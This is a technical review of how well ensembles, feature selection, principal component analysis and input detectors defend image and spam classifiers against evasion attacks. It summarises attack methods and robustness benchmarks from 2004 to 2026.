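# Ensembles, dimensionality reduction and detection as defences against evasion attacks: the evidence on how well they work

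## Evasion attacks and how robustness is measured

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier gives the wrong output. For example, a spammer might misspell words that give spam away, or a malware author might pad a program with code that never runs. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker also tampers with the classifier's training data. Interest in evasion grew sharply from 2014, when researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could fool deep neural networks.

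Of the many proposed defences against evasion attacks, three recur often. The first combines several models, in the hope that an attacker will not fool them all at once. The second reduces the input to its main components or to a learned code, to remove the attacker's change. The third tries to detect manipulated inputs and refuses to classify them. How well each defence appears to work depends heavily on who attacks it and how strong the attack is, so this report covers attacks and measurements first.

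A neural network that reads handwritten digits can serve as an example. Its images come from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so an input x is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes ten scores Z(x), called logits, one for each digit. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the digit with the highest probability is the network's answer. An ordinary network of this kind reads more than 99% of unaltered test images correctly.

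An adversarial example for a digit classifier is an image x′ made by slightly changing a natural image x so that the network misclassifies it. For example, a person still reads the changed image as a 3, but the network classifies it as an 8. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong digit, while a targeted attacker chooses the wrong digit in advance.

Distortion measures how much an attack changes an image, and researchers usually compute it in one of two ways. L2 distortion is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. L-infinity distortion is the largest change to any one pixel. Switching a single pixel from fully off to fully on gives a distortion of 1 on both measures. Shifting all 784 pixels of a 28×28 image by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distortion of 0.1 but an L2 distortion of 2.8, so a limit on one measure permits quite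 different changes from a limit on the other. Neither measure matches human perception exactly, and researchers use them mainly because they are easy to compute and compare.

### How an attacker finds the change

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why tiny changes can fool a classifier. Suppose its score were just a weighted sum of the pixels. An attacker who changes every pixel by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. In a 28-by-28 image, all 784 small changes raise the sum, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

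Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. The attacker starts from the loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image indicates, for every pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

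x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

With ε at 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, one of their digit networks misread 89.4% of the altered images, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read the altered digits easily, since MNIST images are almost pure black and white. Photographs need much smaller changes to fool a network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reprints the group's picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change that no viewer would notice.

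A single gradient step is quick but crude. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for an iterated version, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker repeatedly takes a small step of size α and recomputes the gradient at the new point. After each step, a projection, written Π, moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit.

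xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) ]

Because such a search can get stuck, the attacker repeats it from several random starting points inside the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that attacks that use only gradients would seldom do much better than PGD, but conceded that nobody can ever be certain an attack has found the worst case.

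Both methods fix the distortion in advance and look for an error within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer t. In its L2 form their attack solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The left-hand term is the squared distortion. The right-hand term compares the highest score among the other digits with the target's score, and it falls as the target's score rises relative to that score. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the distortion term dominates and the image never changes enough to alter the answer. The attack succeeds when c is too large, but it changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeatedly halve the search range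 to find the smallest c that works.

The confidence margin κ sets how far the target class's score must exceed the runner-up's. Suppose the target digit 8 has a score of 12 and the runner-up has 9. With κ = 0, the loss is already at its minimum, and the search only has to reduce the distortion. With κ = 5, the search continues until 8 leads by 5. High-margin examples need more distortion, but they are useful against a second model whose scores differ a little.

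Using logits rather than probabilities matters a great deal. Near a natural image, small changes hardly affect the probability of a wrong digit, so c has to be enormous to start the search. Once the image has moved, the probability becomes much more sensitive to further changes, and the same c makes the search overshoot. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests of a probability-based loss, c ended up about a million times larger than necessary.

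They tested their attacks on defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs. Earlier attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks but 0.5% on distilled ones. The new attacks succeeded every time on both. Distillation had stopped the earlier attacks from finding adversarial examples, but the examples still existed.

### What the attacker knows

Now add a detector to the digit reader, a test that flags inputs as manipulated so that the system can reject them. In a 2017 study of ten such detectors, Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, set three attackers on each. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists and works against the bare network. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both network and detector and tries to get past the two together. The limited-knowledge attacker knows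 what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. (Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" differently, for an attacker who can only send queries to the system.)

A static attack is made without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence in place. Either kind can be white-box, where the attacker has the model's parameters, or black-box, where the attacker can only query the model or use a substitute.

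The limited-knowledge attacker relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Transferability often holds even between models trained in different ways on different data. The attacker therefore trains a substitute model on similar data, uses full knowledge of the substitute to make adversarial examples, and tries them on the real system. Transferability is also the usual answer to the objection that real attackers rarely have the target model's parameters, since they may not need them.

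The results for one of the ten detectors depended heavily on the choice of attacker. Grosse and colleagues had added an eleventh class for manipulated digits to their network and trained it on examples of them. The network flagged 98.5% of the images altered by the zero-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the defended network. It succeeded on every image, and the average L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%.

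Surviving the static attack had shown little because that attack did not try to evade the detector. It stopped at the nearest input that fooled the undefended network, which was the kind of input the detector had learned to flag. Other inputs that fool the network lay only slightly further away, and an attacker who includes the detector in the objective finds those instead. A defence that fails a static test will also fail against stronger attackers, but passing one is almost no evidence that it will withstand them. Adaptive tests can also mislead if they are badly designed. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

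### Training against attacks, and proofs

Other research on defences uses adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, as its point of comparison. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as a min-max problem, in which the attacker picks the permitted change to each input that maximises the loss, and the trainer picks the model parameters that minimise the resulting average loss. In the 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the digit network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%, so the improvement came from changing the inputs in the worst-case direction. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls adversarial training the standard approach but notes that it often lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

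Certified robustness is a stronger claim because it requires a proof that no change within a given size alters the prediction for an input. No future attack can overturn a valid certificate. The drawback is that only limited robustness could be proved. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reported that certified methods did not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, when the permitted changes were large.

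### Two yardsticks

Most defences have no proof of robustness, and researchers report one of two numbers. Mean distortion is the average size of the smallest successful change an attack finds, such as the 2.05 and 2.26 above. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated distortion limit.

Robust accuracy at a fixed limit and mean distortion can both be read from a plot of robust accuracy against the limit ε. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when ε is zero and falls as ε grows. The first measure is the height of the curve at the chosen limit. The second is the area under the curve, if images that the network misclassifies without an attack are counted as needing zero distortion. Two defences can therefore have the same mean distortion but quite different robust accuracy at the limit that matters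 to a particular user.

Both numbers are upper bounds on true robustness, and further attacks can only lower them. If the best known attack on an image of a 3 needs a distortion of 2.26, another attack may need only 1.5. Likewise, an image counts towards robust accuracy when every attack tried on it has failed, but an untried attack may succeed. A certificate gives a lower bound, so true robustness lies between the certified value and the best attack's result, often with a wide gap between the two.

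### The standard test, and the quarrel over it

A weak attack gives a loose upper bound on robustness, and for years each research group chose and tuned its own attacks. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist that, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), calls for a diverse set of adaptive attacks and verification that they have converged. Croce and Hein found mistakes even in papers that tried to follow such guidelines, and built a test that needs no tuning.

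AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when a network's scores are all multiplied by the same factor. The second loss guards against a form of gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with nothing to follow. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times.

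Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It is partway between a static and an adaptive attack because it runs against the defended model itself but is not redesigned for each defence.

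RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It covered more than 120 defence models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each model, it lists the AutoAttack figure and the best known figure, in case someone has since found a stronger attack. The usual limits on CIFAR-10 are an L2 distortion of 0.5 or an L-infinity distortion of 8/255, which is eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of a digital image. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

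Even a widely used attack can give different results depending on the software library that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark for the attacks themselves. It pools the results of 102 attacks on nine networks and scores each attack by how close its changes come to the smallest that any of them found. The self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Such gaps often come from small differences in the code, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A team that used the weaker version would report higher robustness for the same model.

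Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to ranking models at a single fixed perturbation limit. They recomputed the AutoAttack ranking of 30 published models at a range of limits. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all ten models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, moved by at least two. The choice of norm matters even more, as the CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L-infinity fell into the bottom half under L2.

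This is quite damaging to the rankings, but less so to the figures themselves. On 13 models held back for testing, the group's own attack ensembles found robust accuracies 1.5 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's on average under L2, while at the standard L-infinity limits AutoAttack remained the stronger test by 0.2 points. The two critiques share several authors, so they amount to one line of criticism more than two, but the concern is not limited to that group. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, lists reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving", and cites work by Li and colleagues in which even a well-established form of adversarial training showed gradient masking under certain settings.

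Another limitation, which matters particularly for filters and detectors, is that Scionis and colleagues used only attacks that follow gradients. They acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or contain steps that have none. The close agreement with AutoAttack therefore comes from models on which gradient attacks work well. If a defence interferes with the gradient, someone still has to design an attack against it.

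## Early evidence from spam filters and the first deep networks, 2004–2015

Research on evasion attacks began with spam filters, about ten years before the first attacks on deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a filter while leaving the message readable. Lowd and Meek extended this work soon after.

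To evade filters, spammers misspelled "bad" words, which are common in spam and rare in ordinary mail, and added "good" words, which are common in ordinary mail. In 2005 they began putting the message in an attached picture, which text filters could not read. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then covered the pictures with random noise to defeat it.

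### Why even weights make a filter harder to evade

Many filters of the period were linear classifiers. Such a filter has a list of d words and gives each word a weight wᵢ, positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests ordinary mail. With xᵢ equal to 1 if word i appears in the message and 0 if it does not, the filter computes

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + w₀

and lets the message through if g(x) is below zero. The constant w₀ sets how much evidence of spam the filter needs.

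Biggio, Fumera and Roli work out the best attack on such a filter in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), which first appeared in a journal in 2013. The attacker knows the weights and goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest. If a word has a positive weight and appears in the message, the attacker misspells it. If it has a negative weight and is missing, the attacker adds it. No other set of the same number of changes lowers the score further.

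Suppose a spam message contains ten words whose weights add up to 10, and w₀ is −5, so the message scores 5. In one filter, two of the words weigh 4 each and the other eight weigh 0.25 each. Misspelling the two heavy words lowers the score to −3, and the message gets through. In a second filter, all ten words weigh 1, so a spammer who relies on misspelling has to change six of them. Both filters give the original message the same score, so a test without an attacker would show no difference between them.

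Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, a paper first published in 2016, describe two ways to measure this. Hardness of evasion is the smallest number of changes that gets a message through, averaged over all spam messages. Weight evenness needs only the weights:

E = 2/(d − 1) · [ d − ( F(1) + F(2) + … + F(d) ) ]

F(k) is the share of the total weight, ignoring signs, that the k heaviest words carry. The evenness E is 0 when one word carries all the weight and 1 when all words weigh the same. If the ten words were the whole vocabulary, E would be 1/3 for the first filter above and 1 for the second.

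Ordinary training does little to spread the weight across features. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes two accurate spam filters that failed on every message once the attacker appended seven good words for one email collection and four for another. In the tests by Biggio, Fumera and Roli, all spam got through after 30 to 50 changes. Their stricter criterion probably explains part of the difference, since they counted a filter as beaten only if it missed all spam even when set to reject a tenth of legitimate mail.

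### Averaging several filters

Researchers had already suggested that a multiple classifier system, which combines the outputs of several classifiers, would be harder to evade because the attacker would have to fool more than one of them. The evidence for this was thin. In 2009, Rodrigues and colleagues showed that an attacker could defeat identity checks based on several biometric traits by faking just one. In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009), Biggio, Fumera and Roli analysed two common ways of combining classifiers, using mathematical models and a case study of the open-source filter SpamAssassin. They later judged the underlying model unrealistic and its results inconclusive.

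Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, tested a different reason for combining filters. Averaging the scores of several linear filters gives another linear filter, in which each word's weight is the average of its weights in the separate filters. If the averaging makes the weights more even, the attacker has to change more words. The combined filter also runs as fast as a single one, because the weights are averaged only once, after training.

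They tried two standard ways of making the separate filters differ. The random subspace method trains each filter on a random subset of the words. A filter that lacks the strongest spam words puts more weight on the weaker ones, so averaging the filters spreads the weight more evenly across words. Kołcz and Teo had proposed almost the same procedure a year earlier. The other method, bagging, trains each filter on a random resample of the emails. This can also reduce the weight of the strongest words, though less directly.

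The three published larger experiments the same year, using 20,000 training emails, 20,000 test emails and a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Bagging made both kinds of linear filter they tested more robust against an attacker who knew the weights. The random subspace method slightly helped one kind, but only when it combined more than five filters. It never helped the other kind, even when it made the weights slightly more uniform.

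The results were almost reversed when the researchers used the same methods to set the weights of SpamAssassin's 549 yes-or-no tests. There the random subspace method worked well and bagging did little. Nine of the tests were far more informative than the rest, and only the random subspace method left them out of some filters. SpamAssassin's default weights, which its developers had tuned by hand, were more even than any the learning algorithms produced. They were also much more robust than a single trained filter's, but less accurate on unmanipulated mail.

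The attacker's knowledge made a larger difference than the averaging. The researchers scored each filter by how much spam it caught while rejecting at most 10% of legitimate mail, with 0.1 as a perfect score. An attacker who knew the weights could lower the score of one kind of filter to 0.08 by changing fewer than 20 words. An attacker with only a rough idea of the weights had to change more than 60 words, and one with no idea which words mattered most had to change more than 400.

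### Smaller vocabularies

Engineers often use feature selection, which keeps only the most informative inputs, to make a classifier faster and stop it from fitting chance patterns in the training data. In the tests described in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, spam filters with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words performed almost equally well on unaltered mail, so accuracy alone gave designers no reason to avoid the smallest. But Biggio and his co-authors concluded that feature selection made the filters less robust to attack. A shorter list concentrates the weight on fewer words, so a spammer needs fewer changes to get a message through.

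Li and Vorobeychik added a second reason in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014). Instead of deleting a word, a spammer can replace it with another that serves the same purpose. If the filter has a weight for "money" but none for "cash", replacing "money" with "cash" removes evidence of spam and takes almost no effort. Dropping more words from the filter gives the spammer more of these substitutes.

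They tested this on two email collections and a set of internet advertisements, with four kinds of classifier. On the Enron emails, they trained classifiers using between 5 and 1,000 words, then simulated a spammer who could send only a limited number of trial messages and change the text only up to a limit. The number of words that gave each classifier its lowest error tended to be higher under attack than without one, whether or not the spammer could use substitutes.

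Li and Vorobeychik's simple remedy treats all variants of a word as one feature, so swapping them has no effect. This often beat existing defences on the Enron emails but did poorly on the other email collection. A more elaborate method, which trains the filter against simulated attackers, did better on all three datasets and used more features as the attackers became stronger.

Zhang and colleagues kept feature selection but changed what it optimises. Their method looks for the feature set θ of a given size that maximises

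G(θ) + λ · S(θ)

where G is accuracy without an attack, S is hardness of evasion and λ sets how much security counts. It adds or removes one feature at a time, retraining the classifier and simulating attacks on each candidate set. In tests on spam and on malicious PDF files, they found that a much smaller feature set could still be made more secure in this way. The cost is the computing time for all the retraining and simulated attacks.

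Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2017), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, dispute the claim that smaller feature sets are less secure. They object to comparing models of different sizes by the total number of changes an attacker must make. If an attacker must change 10 of 100 words to evade one model and 20 of 1,000 to evade another, evading the smaller model takes fewer changes but affects a larger share of its features. When changes were measured as a share of features, their linear classifiers became harder to evade as the feature set shrank. The altered inputs also differed more from genuine ones, which should make them easier to detect.

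Both findings can be true, and which one matters depends on what limits the attacker. A spammer who wants to keep the message readable cares about how many words must change, and by that measure the short list is weaker. The relative measure is more useful if the defender also checks for abnormal inputs. A similar disagreement arose from 2016 onwards, as researchers began projecting inputs onto principal components.

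### Twelve networks instead of one

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging the predictions of several deep networks would protect against attack. If each network had its own weaknesses, averaging might remove them. They trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training images, and attacked the ensemble with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25.

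When the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble, the ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits, slightly more than random guessing among ten digits would. When the attack used the gradient of just one member, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9%, so an attacker with a copy of one network could cause almost as many errors as one with all twelve. A single network of the same general type had misclassified 89.4% in the group's main experiment, so averaging gave no visible benefit against an attacker who knew the whole ensemble.

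Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so an adversarial example that fools one tends to fool the others. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep network and showed them to a simple linear model. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when a strongly non-linear model replaced the linear one. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

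How the attacker's changes are limited also matters. If the limit is on the number of words changed, spreading the weights evenly makes evasion harder because a spammer must change more words. An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every input by up to ε, so only the sum of the absolute weights matters, and the scores of the two ten-word filters above would both shift by 10ε. Averaging models reduces that sum only where their weights have opposite signs and partly cancel, which happens less when the models have learned much the same thing.

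However, the test used only one dataset and a distortion so large that nearly every image was misclassified, which could hide a modest benefit at smaller distortions. The twelve networks also shared a design, and nothing in their training encouraged them to differ.

### Cleaning the image first

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried to remove the attacker's change before classification. Without any defence, their four networks misclassified at most 2% of unaltered MNIST digits and at least 99.6% of attacked ones. Blurring the images helped somewhat. For one network, a light blur cut the error on attacked digits from 99.9% to 43.5% but raised the error on unaltered digits from 1.8% to 2.6%.

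An autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input into a short code and rebuild it, did far better. Gu and Rigazio's version compressed each image's 784 pixels into 128 numbers. They trained it to turn attacked images back into the originals and to leave unaltered images unchanged. With this autoencoder in front, the four networks misclassified between 2.2% and 9.2% of the attacked digits, even when it had been trained on attacks against a different network. With a denoising autoencoder, trained with random noise rather than attacks, the error rates were 4.9% to 11.5%.

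Those attacks were static, since Gu and Rigazio had made them for the bare networks. They then treated the autoencoder and the classifier as one longer network and attacked that. The new attack needed much smaller changes than the attack on the classifier alone. The table gives the average distortion, which they defined as the squared change averaged over the pixels, so the figures cannot be compared with L2 distortions. It also includes a second defence they proposed, the contractive network.

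| Network | Original | With autoencoder | Contractive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based classifier | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

Adding the autoencoder lowered the distortion an attacker needed by 41% to 60%. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder added weaknesses of its own because it had learned to reconstruct images without any information about the classification task. An attacker can compute gradients through the autoencoder as easily as through the classifier, and can exploit the weaknesses of both. The denoising autoencoder had the same problem, and designers of autoencoder defences faced it again in 2017 and 2018.

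The contractive network avoids a separate cleaning step. Its training penalises large changes in a layer's output when the layer's input changes slightly, so that small changes to the image affect the answer less. This raised the distortion needed to fool the network by 8% to 27%, and increased the error on unaltered digits by up to half a percentage point. The attack still succeeded on every image. A simpler method, training with random noise in all layers, gave much of the same gain: it raised the distortion for the 200-unit network to 0.099, against 0.102 with the penalty. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, calls the contractive network's robustness reasonable against the attack its designers used, but notes that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

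### What researchers believed by 2015

Both groups concluded that the main remedy was to change how networks are trained. Gu and Rigazio blamed the training procedure and its objective more than the arrangement of layers. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the nearly linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train, and favoured adversarial training. They also stated that ensembles do not resist adversarial examples.

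They also found that a network can still be fooled even if it has learned what real images look like. A generative model of digits, which learns to represent the images as well as label them, misclassified 0.88% of unaltered digits but 97.5% of digits altered by an attack.

Radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only to inputs close to patterns they have learned, behaved differently. One misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered digits. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the deep versions that resisted attack could not fit their training data well. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, no model at the end of 2014 had both resisted adversarial examples and kept the best accuracy on unaltered images.

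## Principal component analysis as a defence, from 2016

Feature selection drops whole features from a classifier, such as single words or pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA) can be used to drop combinations of features instead, starting with those that vary least in the training data. From 2016, some researchers checked these low-variance combinations for signs of an evasion attack, while others removed them before classification so that an attacker could no longer exploit them.

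### How PCA works

Two neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit are usually both bright or both dark. Plotting their brightness values as a point for every MNIST image gives a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. The average brightness of the two pixels, which determines a point's position along the cloud, varies much more than the difference between them, which determines its position across the cloud. PCA finds axes like these for all 784 pixels at once. The first component is the direction in which the images vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

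To compute the components, the analyst subtracts the average image x̄ from every training image and builds the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The components u₁, u₂, … are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the images along uᵢ. Every image is the average image plus a weighted sum of components, and keeping only the first k of them gives an approximation:

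x ≈ x̄ + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_k u_k, where aᵢ = uᵢ · (x − x̄)

A small share of the components is often enough to approximate an image. Teaching slides from the University of Washington show a face of 1,024 pixels rebuilt fairly well from an average face and ten components. On MNIST, Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022), in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, needed 103 of the 784 components to keep 95% of the variance and 281 to keep 99%.

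A defender can pass the k coefficients straight to the classifier, or rebuild an approximate image from them and classify that. Rebuilding matters for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and so need neighbouring pixels to stay next to each other. PCA chooses directions by variance, without using the labels, so it can reduce accuracy by dropping a low-variance direction that may help to tell a 3 from an 8.

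### Why the low-variance directions might matter

A linear classifier, like the early spam filters, shows when dropping components should help. To change its answer, an attacker has to add a change δ that brings the score w·x + b to zero, so w·δ must equal −(w·x + b). A change of a given length moves the score most when it points along w, and it then moves the score by its own length times the length of w. The shortest successful change is therefore

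distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose an input has two features, x = (2, 0.1), and b is 0. In the training data, the features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. The features are therefore the principal components, and the first accounts for 99.75% of the variance. The table compares two classifiers with the one that either becomes when the defender drops the second feature.

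| Weights w | Score | Length of w | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 2.4 | 4.12 | 0.58 |
| (1, 0.25) | 2.025 | 1.03 | 1.96 |
| (1, 0), second feature dropped | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

Dropping the second feature makes the classifier with weights (1, 4) more than three times as hard to fool, but the classifier with weights (1, 0.25) only 2% harder to fool. Projection helps much only if the classifier relied heavily on the discarded directions.

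The same example shows why a detector might work. The shortest attack on the classifier with weights (1, 4) is a change of (−0.14, −0.56), which pushes the second feature more than four standard deviations from its average. To leave that feature unchanged, an attacker would have to change the first one by 2.4. Against weights of (1, 0.25), leaving the second feature unchanged increases the required change only from 1.96 to 2.03, so an attacker could easily avoid a check on that feature.

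Real classifiers may resemble the one with weights (1, 4), because a feature with a twentieth of the spread needs twenty times the weight to have the same influence on the score. If low-variance components carry any useful information, training may give them large weights, roughly in proportion to 1/√λᵢ. Researchers at Princeton University found that a linear classifier trained on MNIST gave large weights to many of the lowest-variance components, although the first component had the largest weight. Retraining on the leading components alone removed most of this pattern.

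### Checking the last components

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, looked for signs of attack in the principal components that account for the least variance in natural images. They divided each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training data, a step known as whitening, which puts all components on the same scale. After whitening, the coefficients on the last components varied much more in attacked images than in clean ones. The detector computes the variance of these coefficients for each image and flags the image if the variance is too high. It starts at the 700th component for MNIST and at the 2,500th for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each.

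They measured success by the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, which would be 50% for guessing. This chance was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, when the attack was the fast gradient sign method. With an iterative attack, it was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They modified the attack to keep the variance within one standard deviation of the average for clean images, using a penalty that grew without limit as the variance approached either edge of that range. With this penalty, the attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They still warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

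Every MNIST digit altered by the one-step attack had a variance more than 10 billion standard deviations above the clean average. This result should have raised suspicion, because it suggests that something in clean MNIST digits barely varies.

### Dropping the last components

In *Dimensionality reduction as a defense against evasion attacks on machine learning classifiers* (2016), Bhagoji and Mittal at Princeton proposed removing the components instead of checking them. The defender computes the components from the training data, projects that data onto the first k, and trains a new classifier on the result. Every later input goes through the same projection. Bhagoji and Mittal aimed to make adversarial examples lie further from natural inputs and did not claim to eliminate them.

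The group's fuller tests in 2017 used MNIST and a dataset of phone motion-sensor readings. The classifier for the second dataset uses 561 measurements per sample to identify which of six activities, such as walking or sitting, the phone's owner was doing. The white-box attacker knew about the projection and attacked the projection and classifier as a single function.

Linear classifiers benefited most. At an L2 distortion of 0.5, the best possible attack fooled an undefended digit classifier on 99% of the images, but fooled one defended by projection onto 80 principal components on only about 20%. The defence raised the distortion needed to fool the classifier on half the images from 0.16 to 0.95, and lowered accuracy on clean digits from 91.5% to 90.6%. An attacker who did not know about the projection fooled the defended classifier on only 2% of the images at a distortion of 0.5.

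The gain was smaller for a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Keeping 40 components raised the distortion needed for the Carlini–Wagner attack to fool it on 90% of the images by 44%, from 1.5 to 2.16, and lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. For a linear classifier on the phone data, keeping 70 components raised the corresponding distortion by 43%, from 0.65 to 0.93, and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The fivefold and sixfold gains came only from linear classifiers on digits. The group summarised its results more modestly, reporting that attacks succeeded about half as often and accuracy fell by 0.5–2%.

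Shrinking the low-variance components, by multiplying each coefficient by a power of its variance, worked slightly better than removing them. At a distortion of 1.5, the one-step attack fooled the undefended network on 72.4% of the images, the network with 40 components on 39.2%, and the network with shrunken components on 34.4%. Clean accuracy was 97.3%, almost the same as without a defence.

The Princeton researchers noted that attacks often succeeded despite PCA, so they suggested combining it with adversarial training or ensembles. They also found that PCA made a convolutional network only marginally more secure, perhaps because the projection removes local detail that such networks use. This is a serious limitation because convolutional networks were already the most accurate image classifiers.

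### Carlini and Wagner's tests

Carlini and Wagner tested both methods in their 2017 study. On MNIST they found the same difference in the last components that Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported, and traced it to the border of the image. Each digit sits in the middle of its frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last components consist mainly of these pixels, and the last 74 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A typical attack turns the border very slightly grey, which makes their coefficients much larger. Whitening then divides these coefficients by standard deviations close to zero, which would explain the figure of 10 billion. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged.

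On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and attacked images, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported detection scores above 90%. The size of the attacks probably explains much of the gap, because a smaller change to an image has less effect on its principal components. Hendrycks and Gimpel's one-step attack moved nearly every value by 10/255, an L2 distortion of about 2.2. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 distortion of only 0.17 against one undefended CIFAR-10 network.

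Carlini and Wagner also defeated the detector on MNIST, by restricting their attack to the first k components. This left the later coefficients unchanged from the natural image, so no test of those coefficients could detect the attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel's own attempt had failed because their search did not find the suitable images that existed.

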